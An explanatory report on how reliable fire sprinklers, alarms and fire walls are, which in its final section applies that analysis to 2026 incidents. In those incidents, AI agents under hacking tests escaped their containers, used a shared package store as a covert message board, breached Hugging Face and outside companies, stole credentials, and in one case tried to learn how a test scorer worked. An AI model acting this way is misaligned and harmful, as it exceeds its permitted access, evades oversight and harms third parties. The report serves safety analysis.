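Water pipes run along the ceiling to sprinkler heads, each plugged by a heat-sensitive part such as a glass bulb. According to CDC's *Fire Sprinkler Systems*, heads release water at about 165°F (74°C). Each head opens separately, so only those near the fire spray water. According to NFPA Journal (2022), only one head opened in 77% of the US fires where sprinklers operated between 2015 and 2019, and five or fewer opened in 97%.

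Most sprinkler systems are wet-pipe systems, whose pipes are always full of water. Water would freeze in an unheated warehouse, so the pipes of a dry-pipe system hold compressed air instead. When a sprinkler head opens, the air escapes, and the drop in pressure opens a valve that lets the water in. The water arrives later than in a wet-pipe system, and the valve is an extra part that can fail.

Sprinklers often control a fire without putting it out. Designers commonly assume that the fire will give off no more heat than it did when the first sprinkler opened, and that firefighters will extinguish it.

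### Reliability, efficacy and effectiveness

Frank, Gravestock and colleagues (2013), in *A review of sprinkler system effectiveness studies*, use three measures. Reliability is the probability that the system activates and supplies water when there is a fire. Efficacy is the probability that the system then affects the fire as its designers intended. Effectiveness combines the two:

effectiveness = reliability × efficacy.

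A system that is out of service for repairs counts as unreliable, even if nothing in it is broken. The distinction between reliability and efficacy is also useful for agents, because a monitor's published catch rate measures only its efficacy. If a monitor catches 83% of harmful commands when it is running, but somebody has switched it off in a quarter of sessions, its effectiveness is 0.75 × 0.83, or about 62%.

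Effectiveness doesn't measure how much harm a system prevents. A fire has to grow before it can open a sprinkler, and NFPA Journal (2024) notes that someone whose clothes are burning may be fatally injured before then. Death rates are also hard to interpret, because neither the US nor the UK comparison isolates the effect of sprinklers. In US homes with sprinklers, the death rate per fire was 89% lower than in homes with no automatic extinguishing system. In the UK, the National Fire Sprinkler Network's *Incidence of Deaths and Injuries in Sprinklered Buildings* (2019) gives one death per 105 fires in homes with sprinklers, a higher rate than the one per 142.5 in homes generally. The UK figure is based on very few deaths, and British landlords and councils tend to fit sprinklers for people who are already at high risk.

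### The American record

Bieber's *NFPA sprinkler statistics*, written for the German testing company VdS, summarises NFPA's latest sprinkler report, which came out in April 2024 and covers 2017 to 2021. Sprinklers operated in 92% of fires large enough to trigger them and were effective in 97% of the fires in which they operated, or 89% overall. These figures exclude buildings with only partial protection and fires that started where there were no sprinklers.

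These figures have hardly changed in years. For 2010 to 2014, NFPA (2017) reported 92%, 96% and 88%, with about 660 failures to operate a year. The main cause, that somebody had shut the system off, hasn't changed either. It accounted for 59% of those failures, compared with 61% in the latest data and 64% for 2004 to 2008 in NFPA's *Sprinkler fact sheet*.

The table applies the latest percentages to 1,000 fires large enough to trigger sprinklers.

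| Cause | Did not operate | Operated but did not control the fire |
|---|---|---|
| System turned off | 49 | – |
| Someone intervened by hand | 12 | 1 |
| Damaged components | 7 | 2 |
| Lack of maintenance | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong type of system for the fire | 5 | 3 |
| Water did not reach the fire | – | 13 |
| Not enough water | – | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 28 |

If every system that was turned off had instead been on and worked, sprinklers would have operated in about 97% of the fires, and their effectiveness would have risen from 89% to about 94%. Preventing every failure to operate caused by a damaged component would have raised effectiveness only to 90%.

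The ineffective cases have a different pattern. Bieber suggests that new furniture or a changed room layout can block water from reaching the fire. Water can also run short because the building's use has changed. For example, if a hotel starts keeping foam mattresses in a room designed for storing chairs, the sprinklers may be too weak for the fire even though every part works.

Sprinklers work best when they reach a fire early. They were effective in 99% of cases where one head opened, but in only 82% where 11 or more did. A fire that is already out of control opens more heads, so the lower figure doesn't mean that extra heads are harmful.

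Dry-pipe systems failed to operate in 14% of fires, compared with 7% for wet-pipe systems. An earlier NFPA report shows a similar gap for 2005 to 2009, when wet pipes operated in 92% of fires and dry pipes in 80%. VdS requires a thorough inspection of wet pipes after 25 years and of dry pipes after half that time. This fits the view that extra parts give a system more ways to fail, although dry pipes also tend to be in colder and perhaps less closely watched buildings.

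### The British figure of 94%

The UK's record appears to be better. The National Fire Sprinkler Network's *Efficiency and Effectiveness of Sprinkler Systems in the United Kingdom* (2017) covers 2,294 fires in buildings with sprinklers, most of them between 2011 and 2015. The sprinklers operated in 945 fires and did not operate in 1,316. Where sprinklers operated and fire services recorded the result, they had controlled or extinguished 99% of the fires. The report puts sprinkler reliability at 94%.

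Its summary seems to derive that 94% from the wrong fires. Fire services gave a reason for 879 of the cases in which sprinklers didn't operate. Often the fire was too small or was in a part of the building without sprinklers. In only 57 of the 879 should the system have worked, and the summary concludes that this "indicates" a reliability of 94%. But

(879 − 57) ÷ 879 = 93.5%

is the share of non-operations that had a good excuse. The fires in which sprinklers did operate don't enter into it. If sprinklers had worked in only 10 fires instead of 945, this calculation would still give 94%.

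The main text has a sounder definition, which divides the fires in which sprinklers operated by those in which they should have:

945 ÷ (945 + 57) = 94.3%.

The two results agree by coincidence. Even the sounder version counts none of the remaining 437 non-operations as failures, though nobody recorded a reason for them. If failures were as common among them as among the 879, there would be about 85 failures in all, and reliability would be 945 ÷ 1,030, or about 92%, which matches the American figure.

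The figure of 57 failures is partly an estimate. Fire services identified 46 failures, and the analysts seem to have added about 11 to allow for 323 cases marked only as "other". Eighteen of the 57 were systems that somebody had turned off, a smaller share than in the US. Owners may have taken some of those 18 out of use permanently, in which case they weren't really failures.

The 2019 follow-up repeats the faulty explanation. The 94% and 99% figures still appear in the 2025–26 *Sprinkler Saves Annual* from BAFSA, the British sprinkler trade association.

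### Why estimates run from 70% to 99.5%

Frank and colleagues found published estimates of sprinkler effectiveness ranging from 70.1% to 99.5%, or from about 60 failures in every 200 fires to one. Much of the gap comes from which fires the researchers counted.

The 70.1% comes from a 2004 study of Ontario fires by Juneja, who counted a failure whenever a building's sprinklers didn't operate, even if the fire was tiny or in a part of the building they didn't cover. Frank and colleagues consider this too harsh. The 99.5% comes from a 1988 study by Marryatt, who left out every fire that didn't set off a sprinkler. That excludes the most common kind of failure, in which the system can't operate because its water is shut off.

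The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. In London between 1996 and 2005, sprinklers failed to operate in 12 of 163 fires, or 7.4%. The British Automatic Fire Sprinkler Association (BAFSA) argues that six of the 12 weren't failures, because three fires were outside the protected area and three produced too little heat to set off the sprinklers. Excluding those six lowers the rate to 3.8%. BAFSA's reasoning is sound, although it has an interest in the lower figure.

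Studies also differ on what counts as success. Marryatt called a result satisfactory if damage stayed within 20% of the value of the building and its contents. NFPA rated sprinklers satisfactory in 96% of fires between 1925 and 1964, but some of those fires opened dozens of sprinkler heads. A British guideline suggests counting a system as effective only if four or fewer heads open. By that standard, the NFPA figure falls to 71%.

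Finally, the results depend on who reports a fire, and whether anyone does. Most of the data come from firefighters, who aren't sprinkler specialists and may not know whether a system was meant to cover the room that burned. They also never see many of the successes, because a single sprinkler head may put out a fire before anyone calls them. One British estimate, based on data from 1966 to 1972, was that firefighters attended only 55% of the fires expected in buildings with sprinklers. If the same were true of the American data, and sprinklers had dealt with all the missing fires, effectiveness would be about 94% instead of 89%.

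Frank and colleagues think the most likely value for sprinkler reliability in general is between 90% and 95%. Their analysis of New Zealand's fire reports gave 86%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points because so many reports were ambiguous. They advise designers to use a range and give more weight to data from their own country.

### Estimates from parts and estimates from fires

All the figures so far come from records of fires. Engineers can also estimate a system's reliability from the failure rates of its parts. If a part fails λ times a year on average, the chance that it has failed within t years of its last check is

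1 − e^(−λt).

A part that fails once every 50 years on average has about a 2% chance of failing within a year of an inspection. Engineers combine such figures in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which parts' failures would stop the whole system.

One such study, by Hauptmanns and colleagues in 2008, considered 60 events that could contribute to failure. In the system they examined, they estimated the chance of failure at 5.5% for the main valve assembly, 0.31% for the pumps, 0.071% for the pipes and 0.0064% for the water supply. If all four have to work and they fail independently, the system has about a 94% chance of delivering water, and the valve assembly accounts for nearly all the risk.

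Component studies can overstate a system's reliability because few of them include failures caused by people. In 1979, Watanabe used maintenance records from 97 Japanese systems to estimate that they were 98% effective. But most failures in real fires occur because somebody has shut the system off, intervened by hand or installed the wrong kind of system. Owners' choices about whether to take part may also skew the results. An Australian team got data from 23 of the 60 high-rise office buildings it approached, and suspected that the others might have had worse maintenance.

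Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the parts fail independently, but a neglected building may have a corroded pipe, a dead pump and a stuck valve at the same time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying fault disables several things at once.

Fire records seldom describe sprinkler systems in enough detail to compare designs, so component studies are more useful for that purpose. *Availability of SMART sprinkler system*, from the large property insurer FM Global, compares ordinary wet sprinklers with a newer type triggered by electronic smoke detectors. The newer type was less likely to be in working order, but inspecting it twice a year instead of once roughly halved the gap. Its critical parts included the detector, control unit and electric valve.

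Frank and colleagues recommend starting from the fire records and using component data only to adjust them. For instance, an engineer judging whether an alarm on the water valve is worth buying should estimate how many of the recorded failures it would have prevented.

### Smoke alarms

*Estimates of the Operational Reliability of Fire Protection Systems* (Bukowski, Budnick and Schemel, 1999) points out that a smoke alarm has to both detect smoke and alert someone. That person then has to get out or call for help. Working alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024).

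How often smoke alarms work depends heavily on their power supply. In fires large enough to trigger them, alarms wired into the mains operated 94% of the time and battery alarms 81%, according to NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*. Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms* reports that 43% of the alarms that failed had missing or disconnected batteries.

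Some of those people had probably taken the battery to use in something else, but a 2015 NFPA summary lists nuisance alarms as the leading reason people disconnect alarms. UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024) identifies cooking as the usual cause. An alarm above the kitchen door may go off every week for years without a fire. Its owner learns to ignore it, much as staff do when 98% of a monitor's alerts are false, and eventually takes the battery out. The alarm then fails because it was too sensitive, although the records show only a missing battery.

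*NFPA highlights importance of working smoke alarms in U.S. homes* (Fire & Safety Journal Americas, 2024) reports a survey in which a third of households said they never test their smoke alarms. Around 16% of households that believed all their alarms worked found a problem with at least one when they tested them.

There is much less evidence on the alarm systems in larger buildings. Nyyssönen, Rajakko and Keski-Rahkonen reviewed the literature for Finland's VTT research centre in *On the reliability of fire detection and alarm systems* and could only roughly estimate some failure rates. In a California survey of 46,339 systems, cited by BuildingReports, 73% of respondents blamed failures on poor maintenance, but that figure reflects only their opinion.

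An alarm does nothing to the fire itself, so losses can be very large even when it works perfectly. NFPA Journal (2024) lists 32 American fires in 2022 with very large property losses. All 15 for which it had information on detection had detectors. These worked as designed in 13 fires, and nobody reported a failure in the other two. The list includes only very destructive fires, so it can't show how often alarms help.

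### The closed valve

"Shut off" in the American sprinkler data nearly always means that the system had no water supply, according to BAFSA. Usually someone had closed a valve. NFPA's data don't show why. Some people probably closed it for a repair and forgot to reopen it, while others had stopped using the system altogether.

A closed sprinkler valve is a latent failure, a fault that stays unnoticed until somebody needs the safeguard. The heads and pipes look the same whether the valve is open or closed, and the building functions normally. A burst pipe gets fixed because it floods the floor.

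A latent failure does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose somebody leaves a valve shut by mistake once every 20 years on average, and only an inspection would reveal it. With yearly inspections the valve stays shut for about six months each time, so the building has no working sprinklers 2.5% of the time. Monthly inspections would cut that to about 0.2%, even if the mistake happened just as often. A 1980 study of sprinklers at four nuclear power plants similarly found that the chance of a wrongly closed valve and the time between inspections affected reliability more than anything else in its fault trees.

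An electrical monitor on the valve can reveal the mistake much sooner. VdS has for years required systems to monitor their own readiness, but Bieber notes that this is at most optional under other rules.

In August 2015, a sprinkler system with no shut-off kept a fire from spreading in a joinery workshop in Nottingham, England, although nobody had maintained the system for more than 15 years. It was very old and ran straight off the town's water main, and the owner didn't know it was live. When a dust extractor caught fire, one sprinkler head opened and contained the fire. Afterwards a contractor had to come and work out how to turn the system off.

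## How reliable fire walls and fire doors have proved

Sprinklers most often fail because somebody has left a valve shut, which can't happen with a wall. But fire can get through a wall where people have cut holes for pipes and cables, or through a fire door they have wedged open. It is much harder to find out how often this happens than how often sprinklers work.

### What a fire resistance rating means

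Compartmentation divides a building with fire-resisting walls, floors and doors to keep a fire where it starts. A compartment can be as small as a flat or as large as a warehouse. The official World Trade Center investigation, quoted in Schulte (2005), found that sprinklers are meant to stop a fire spreading beyond about 1,500 square feet (140 m²). Compartmentation limits more severe but rarer fires, typically with partitions around areas of about 7,500 square feet (700 m²).

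A wall or door gets its rating from a furnace test. A laboratory mounts a sample in front of a furnace and raises the temperature along a standard curve. In Europe the curve comes from the international standard ISO 834:

T = 20 + 345 log₁₀(8t + 1),

where T is the temperature in °C and t is the time in minutes. The furnace reaches about 840°C after half an hour and 945°C after an hour.

Botma (2013), in *Research to the performance and adequacy of fire compartmentation*, a master's thesis from Delft, describes how a sample can fail a fire-resistance test. It loses its integrity when gaps open or flames get through. It loses its insulation when the side away from the fire warms by more than 140°C on average or 180°C at any point. A loadbearing wall must also keep carrying its load. A 60-minute rating means that a sample met the criteria that apply to it for at least an hour on the test's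 heating curve, but a wall with that rating may fail sooner in a real fire.

### From the furnace to the building

Botma reproduces data from fifty full-scale laboratory fires, many of which were more intense than the standard curve, although the curve is based on the assumption that no real fire heats up faster, lasts longer or gets hotter. Other fires are far less intense than the curve. The same rating may be required in a concrete plant, which contains little that can burn, and in a sawmill, which contains a great deal.

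The sample that passed the test may also be better than the product sold. Laboratories generally report only successful tests, so a design that fails four times and passes the fifth still gets its rating. If a design had a 20% chance of passing each test, five attempts would give it a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of a rating.

Test furnaces hold wall samples of less than about 4 by 4 metres, but a real wall is often much larger and interacts with the building around it. In a severe fire, a steel-framed floor can sag by up to a twentieth of its span, which is 50 cm on a 10-metre span. A wall that carries no load typically has a gap of only about 1 cm along its edges to allow for movement. If it stands near the middle of the span, the sagging floor can make it collapse even though its materials would have survived the furnace test.

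Some of the errors make walls look less protective than they are. In a room at 20°C, a wall fails the insulation test if any point on its far side exceeds 200°C. Timber doesn't catch fire from a flame until about 270°C, or spontaneously until at least 330°C, so a wall can fail the test well before it would set fire to timber behind it.

A fire wall or door also has to be installed the way it was in the laboratory test. A surveyor writing for RICS, the British surveyors' professional body, found door frames in a group of tower blocks that didn't match the manufacturer's test data and so wouldn't have resisted fire for the required time. IFSEC Global reports that an undamaged door from Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017, should have lasted 30 minutes in a test but failed in half that time. The article's writer, who inspects buildings, thinks many doors rated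 for 30 or 60 minutes would last only 10 to 15, though this estimate is based on site visits rather than measurements.

### Why the record is thin

A sprinkler leaves fairly clear evidence of whether it operated, but to judge a wall, an investigator has to work out whether the fire reached it, whether it had any openings, and whether it held for as long as it should have. Bukowski and colleagues reviewed the literature on detectors, sprinklers and compartmentation in 1999, but could cover compartmentation only "to a limited extent". The New Zealand Fire Service Commission's *Effectiveness of Fire Safety Systems for Use in Quantitative Risk Assessments* (2008) analysed sprinklers, alarms and the fans that keep smoke out of stairwells, but not walls.

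Kelly argues in *How Effective is a Passive Fire Protection System?* that nobody can judge how well barriers perform without a detailed forensic examination of each fire scene. Investigators don't do this routinely, he writes, and the fire often destroys the evidence. Kelly wrote for the National Fire Sprinkler Association, which represents the American sprinkler industry.

He estimates their performance anyway, using American reports of how far flames spread in buildings without sprinklers. He leaves out fires that stayed within part of a room, since these did not test a barrier. In his worst case, he counts a barrier as successful only if the fire stayed within its room or compartment. In his best case, he also counts fires that stayed on their floor. The success rate for offices is 30% in the worst case and 72% in the best, and for storage buildings it is 8% and 55%.

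The best case depends on Kelly's guess that about half of the buildings had no passive protection. Kelly halved the failure rate to allow for this. For offices, the resulting success rate of 72% implies that 56 of every 100 fires spread beyond their floor. If all 50 unprotected buildings were among the 56, only 6 of the 50 protected ones failed, and barriers succeeded 88% of the time. If fires spread equally often in both groups, barriers succeeded only 44% of the time. Kelly's 72% lies between these, but the data give no reason to prefer it to any other figure in the range.

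His more general argument is stronger, because a record of where the flames stopped doesn't show why they stopped there. But the reliability of passive protection may still be measurable. Investigators in the Netherlands and Prague have examined on a small scale whether barriers worked in real fires, and Botma recommends a database for doing this systematically.

### Large fires in the Netherlands

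The Dutch fire service institute, Nibra, studied 122 building fires from 2001 that each caused more than a million euros of damage. Botma gives the study's counts.

| Protection | Buildings that had it | Cases where it played a part | Cases where it did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire compartmentation | 43 | 32 | 15 |
| Self-closing doors | 25 | 15 | 12 |

As with sprinklers, the failure rate depends heavily on which fires one counts. Botma puts it at 35% (15 of 43) for compartmentation, or 47% counting only the fires in which compartmentation played a part. For self-closing doors, the corresponding rates are 48% and 80%.

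All these rates probably exaggerate how often barriers fail, because the study includes only fires that caused more than a million euros of damage, and a barrier that holds often keeps the damage below that. Suppose 1,000 fires reach a compartment wall and the wall holds in 900 of them. If 5% of the contained fires and 40% of the others cause more than a million euros of damage, the study would include 45 contained fires and 40 that got through. The failure rate in the study would then be 47%, when the true rate was 10%.

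The study also found that fires stayed in their compartment in 56% of the buildings that predated the national building code of 1992 and in 83% of newer ones. Botma suggests this is because newer buildings had undergone fewer alterations, but the inspection reports he analysed show similar faults in old and new buildings, so the reason remains unclear.

### Probabilities used in design

Engineers who calculate fire risk need failure probabilities even when the evidence is poor. Botma lists typical values of 5% for a compartment or floor, 30% for a fire door and 10% for a self-closing door to a protected stairway. He notes that the 30% is close to a Dutch figure of 28%, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support the 30%. The Dutch figure is 12 failures of self-closing doors divided by all 43 buildings with compartmentation, whether or not they had such doors.

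If the 5% applies to the wall alone, these figures imply that whether a barrier works depends mostly on its doors. If doors fail independently, a wall with one ordinary fire door would have a 0.95 × 0.70 = 67% chance of working, and a wall with three would have a 0.95 × 0.70³ = 33% chance. But people who wedge one door open probably wedge others too, so failures would cluster in certain buildings, and a wall with three doors would have a better than 33% chance of working.

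British engineers have often taken their probabilities from PD 7974-7, a guide to fire risk calculations from BSI, the national standards body. *A Critical Evaluation of BS PD 7974-7* (Manes and Rush, 2018) points out that most of the data in the guide's 2003 edition date from 1966 to 1987. It also found that fires in modern American buildings could be less than a tenth as frequent as the guide implied. *Assessing fire frequency and structural fire behaviour* (Manes and Rush, 2020) made a similar comparison with English fires and noted that the guide doesn't explicitly describe how its data were obtained.

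Neither comparison tested whether walls and doors hold, so on that question the guide is old and obscure but has not been shown to be wrong. The 2019 edition gives its probabilities for information only. The probabilities that Manes and Rush list from it include the reliability of sprinklers but not of walls or doors. An amended version, BSI's *Application of fire safety engineering principles to the design of buildings* (2021), is current but under review.

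A panel of experts in the Warrington study estimated the reliability of fire-resisting construction at 70% and that of sprinklers at 95–96%. FCIA, a trade association for firms that seal openings in fire walls, quotes these figures in a presentation even though they are unfavourable to passive protection. But the figures are opinions, not counts of fires, and experts may agree only because they have read the same literature.

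### Wedged doors and unsealed holes

Inspectors can examine barriers before a fire destroys the evidence. The British Fire Door Inspection Scheme surveyed its inspectors in early 2020 about more than 100,000 inspections in over 2,700 buildings. According to TTJ, a timber trade magazine, the inspectors had condemned about 30% of the doors for poor installation, such as excessive gaps around the door or the wrong kind of foam. Owners who call in inspectors may already suspect a problem, so the doors may not be typical.

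Botma analysed confidential inspection reports on 27 Dutch government buildings. Of these buildings, 92% had at least one faulty fire door, and 88% had at least one fault where a duct or pipe passed through a barrier. About 60% had compartments larger than the rules for new buildings allow. A large building with one bad door among hundreds counts as faulty, so these figures don't show how many doors or seals would have failed in a fire.

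To find out how much the faults mattered, Botma asked fire engineers to judge how soon each kind would let a fully developed fire through. The results combine those judgements with how common the faults were.

| Time after the fire has fully developed | Compartments where faults would have let it through |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6% |
| 15 minutes | 36% |
| 30 minutes | 56% |

The estimates leave out firefighters, who might stop the fire first, and barriers that fail without any fault, for instance because the fire is hotter than the test furnace was. The increase over time is more informative than the exact percentages. A wall with a badly sealed pipe may hold back a fire for ten minutes, whereas a sprinkler system with a closed valve does nothing from the start.

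About 70% of the faults arose during construction, maintenance or alterations. Someone who runs a new cable through a wall may not know that it is a fire wall, and the cable works whether or not anyone seals the hole. Anyone walking past can see a fire door wedged open, but a hole above a suspended ceiling can go unnoticed for decades. Exempting a command from a sandbox leaves a similar hole, because once the command works, nothing prompts anyone to reconsider the exemption.

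### Where fires got through and where one stopped

Fire investigators in Prague recorded how fires spread between compartments in 74 cases in 2011. In 26 of them, the doors or the seals around openings were unsuitable or missing. Fire crossed through the building's construction in 19 cases and through a frame or partition with too little fire resistance in 16. In 12 it passed through unsealed holes around services such as pipes. The remaining case had some other fault. Some occupants also helped the fire spread by leaving doors and windows open to let smoke out.

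The Prague records include only fires that escaped their compartment, so they can't show how often barriers fail. In 38 of the 74 cases, the fire spread through doors, seals or unsealed holes. The other fires spread mainly through the construction itself or through weak frames and partitions, so closing every door and filling every hole would not have contained them all.

In October 1977, a masonry fire wall stopped a fire at a Ford parts warehouse in Merkenich, Germany. Although the sprinklers were operating, the fire destroyed 800,000 square feet (74,000 m²) of warehousing worth more than $100 million, but the wall saved another 500,000 square feet of warehousing and factory space. Staff had stacked goods high and temporarily stored highly combustible materials in the warehouse, and the alarm came late. This account comes from PCI, which represents the precast concrete industry and chose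 the example to argue for compartmentation. The case shows that a wall can stop a fire that has overwhelmed working sprinklers, but not how often that happens.

### Comparing passive and active protection

People who call passive protection more reliable sometimes mean only that it needs no trigger. That is true of a wall or a closed door by definition, so it doesn't need fire statistics to support it.

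Passive fire protection needs upkeep, though some people use "passive" to mean that it doesn't. The Portland Cement Association, an American industry group, writes that the fire protection provided by concrete and masonry doesn't need routine inspection and maintenance. This is nearly right for a solid wall that nobody ever alters, but most walls have openings. Inspectors using the British government's *Fire doors checklist (accessible)*, updated in August 2025, check each door's glazing, hinges, locks, gaps, seals and self-closing device, and whether anyone has altered it or wedged it open.

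Nobody has established that passive protection fails less often than active protection, which is the claim that matters most for choosing between safeguards. American sprinklers control about 89% of the fires large enough to set them off. A bare wall with a 5% chance of failure would be more reliable than that, but adding one ordinary fire door would make it much less reliable than the sprinklers. The Warrington panel also favoured sprinklers. None of these figures for barriers is good enough to settle the question.

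Even with better data, the two success rates would measure different things. Kelly warns that a sprinkler succeeds when it controls the fire, whereas a barrier can succeed while everything on one side of it burns. A barrier's success rate also depends on how long it has to hold, which is usually longer for protecting property than for protecting people. The engineers estimated that, allowing for faults, 94% of compartments would still hold after five minutes, when people might be leaving, but only 44% after half an hour, when the goods next door would still need protection. Botma found that poor compartmentation was seldom decisive in fatal fires, although nobody records the cases in which a wall saved someone.

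## How both kinds of safeguard failed in the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute each disclosed that agents had broken into other people's systems, or tried to, during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Developers run such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it. There are only a few of these cases, but some are documented almost minute by minute, while fire statistics cover thousands of fires and seldom describe any one failure in detail.

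### OpenAI's test environment

The best-documented case began at OpenAI and ended with the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded.

Each agent ran in its own container without a direct internet connection. Because agents need to install software packages, they could reach a shared internal package store, which ran a program called Artifactory. Many of them used the same credential to access it.

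OpenAI had left out the filters that stop its public models from hacking, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. It had also left out the automatic reviewer that its products use to check agents' commands. Containment therefore depended on the passive barriers around the agents and on general security alarms.

### Warnings in May and June

The problems began in training runs, before any ExploitGym agent was involved. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't download, so it left a note in Artifactory, the package store, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. The shared credential let them write files, so they could do this without breaking anything.

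On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it fetch material from the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. In its account, OpenAI mentions no attempt to close the route before July, and agents were still using it in June.

On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day a security tool raised an alarm about scanning of the research network. Investigators traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

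Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may explain the advice. But the investigators already knew that the agents were using the package store in unintended ways, so the scan was not their only evidence.

### A partial repair and a restart

Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, rebuilt it without the shared credential, and blocked the weak points they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

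The repairs stopped at least three attempts to reach outside addresses. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in Artifactory. Later that day they set up a new message board, using folder names as messages.

On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which those controls didn't cover well enough.

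Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host material that would help. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and were already public. At 04:38 on 11 July agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's own systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories.

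Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a system that uses an AI model to sort security alerts. Its staff then asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safety filters, which are also active safeguards, misclassified the requests as attacks and blocked them because the records were full of attack commands. The staff had to use a model running on their own computers instead.

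### The alert on 19 July

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory triggered an alarm at OpenAI. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 and had blocked all new ones by 20 July. Between the alarm and the first stops, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also took control of a server underlying Artifactory. In a separate run that day, agents regained administrator access with key material left over from the earlier break-in, which nobody had known to remove.

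Stopping the test did not shut down every copy of the models. OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### How long each failure lasted

The table lists the main failures at OpenAI. Several of them overlapped, so the times don't add up to a total.

| Safeguard | Kind | How it failed | How long it went uncorrected |
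|---|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Passive | The shared credential let agents leave each other messages | 54 days (12 May to 5 July) |
| Block on direct internet access | Passive | Agents sent requests through a flaw in Artifactory | 40 days (26 May to 5 July) |
| Staff noticing forbidden internet access | Active | OpenAI reports no action in response | 40 days (26 May to 5 July) |
| Network alarm of 27 June | Active | Staff advised that the run could continue | 8 days (27 June to 5 July) |
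| Rebuilt Artifactory | Passive | Agents found another flaw and another way to leave messages | 12 days (8 to 20 July) |
| Monitoring after the restart | Active | No alarm led to a response | 11 days (8 to 19 July) |
| Response to the alarm of 19 July | Active | It worked, but agents did more damage first | 5 hours 34 minutes |

All three passive failures involved Artifactory. It was supposed to supply packages while containers cut agents off from the internet and from each other, but agents used it to get around both limits. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A second container around each agent would not have helped if both containers had let the agent reach the same package store.

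The active safeguards had enough time to stop the break-in. Agents obtained Hugging Face's secrets 45 days after they first reached the internet through Artifactory and two weeks after the June alarm. Even after the restart, more than three days passed between the first outside connection and the break-in. A 72-minute response, as in the earlier hypothetical example, would have been fast enough at any of these points. The failure was in noticing the activity or deciding to stop it. Speed became important only on 19 July, when agents were already moving through OpenAI's own systems.

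### What the outside reviewers examined

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

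The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions. Either way, the attack may have been unnecessary. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce valid flags, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

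OpenAI decided which dates the reviewers could examine, and their review didn't cover how the company detected and investigated the incidents or what repairs it planned. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July, but OpenAI is the only source for who noticed what in May and June and what they decided. Much of its account of those two months is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

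### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest happened in April.

Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Neither company knew, and nobody was monitoring the test logs in real time.

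In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model found the real company online and broke into its systems, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude then used to enter the company's database.

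The third incident involved an unreleased research model whose target machine had shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for the target and broke into systems unrelated to the test. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but its decision to stop was not a reliable substitute for a barrier. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays.

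Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because the company had overlooked a set of records. It found the incident in August while collecting material for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to use the command provided for giving up, but a configuration error stopped it from working. After trying other ways to reach the target, the model broke into an outside system. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

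The broken command may have mattered a great deal. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave the research model from the third incident a clear way to abandon its task. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone.

All of these agents could reach the internet without having to defeat a barrier. The two affected companies that Anthropic could contact in July hadn't noticed the intrusions, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

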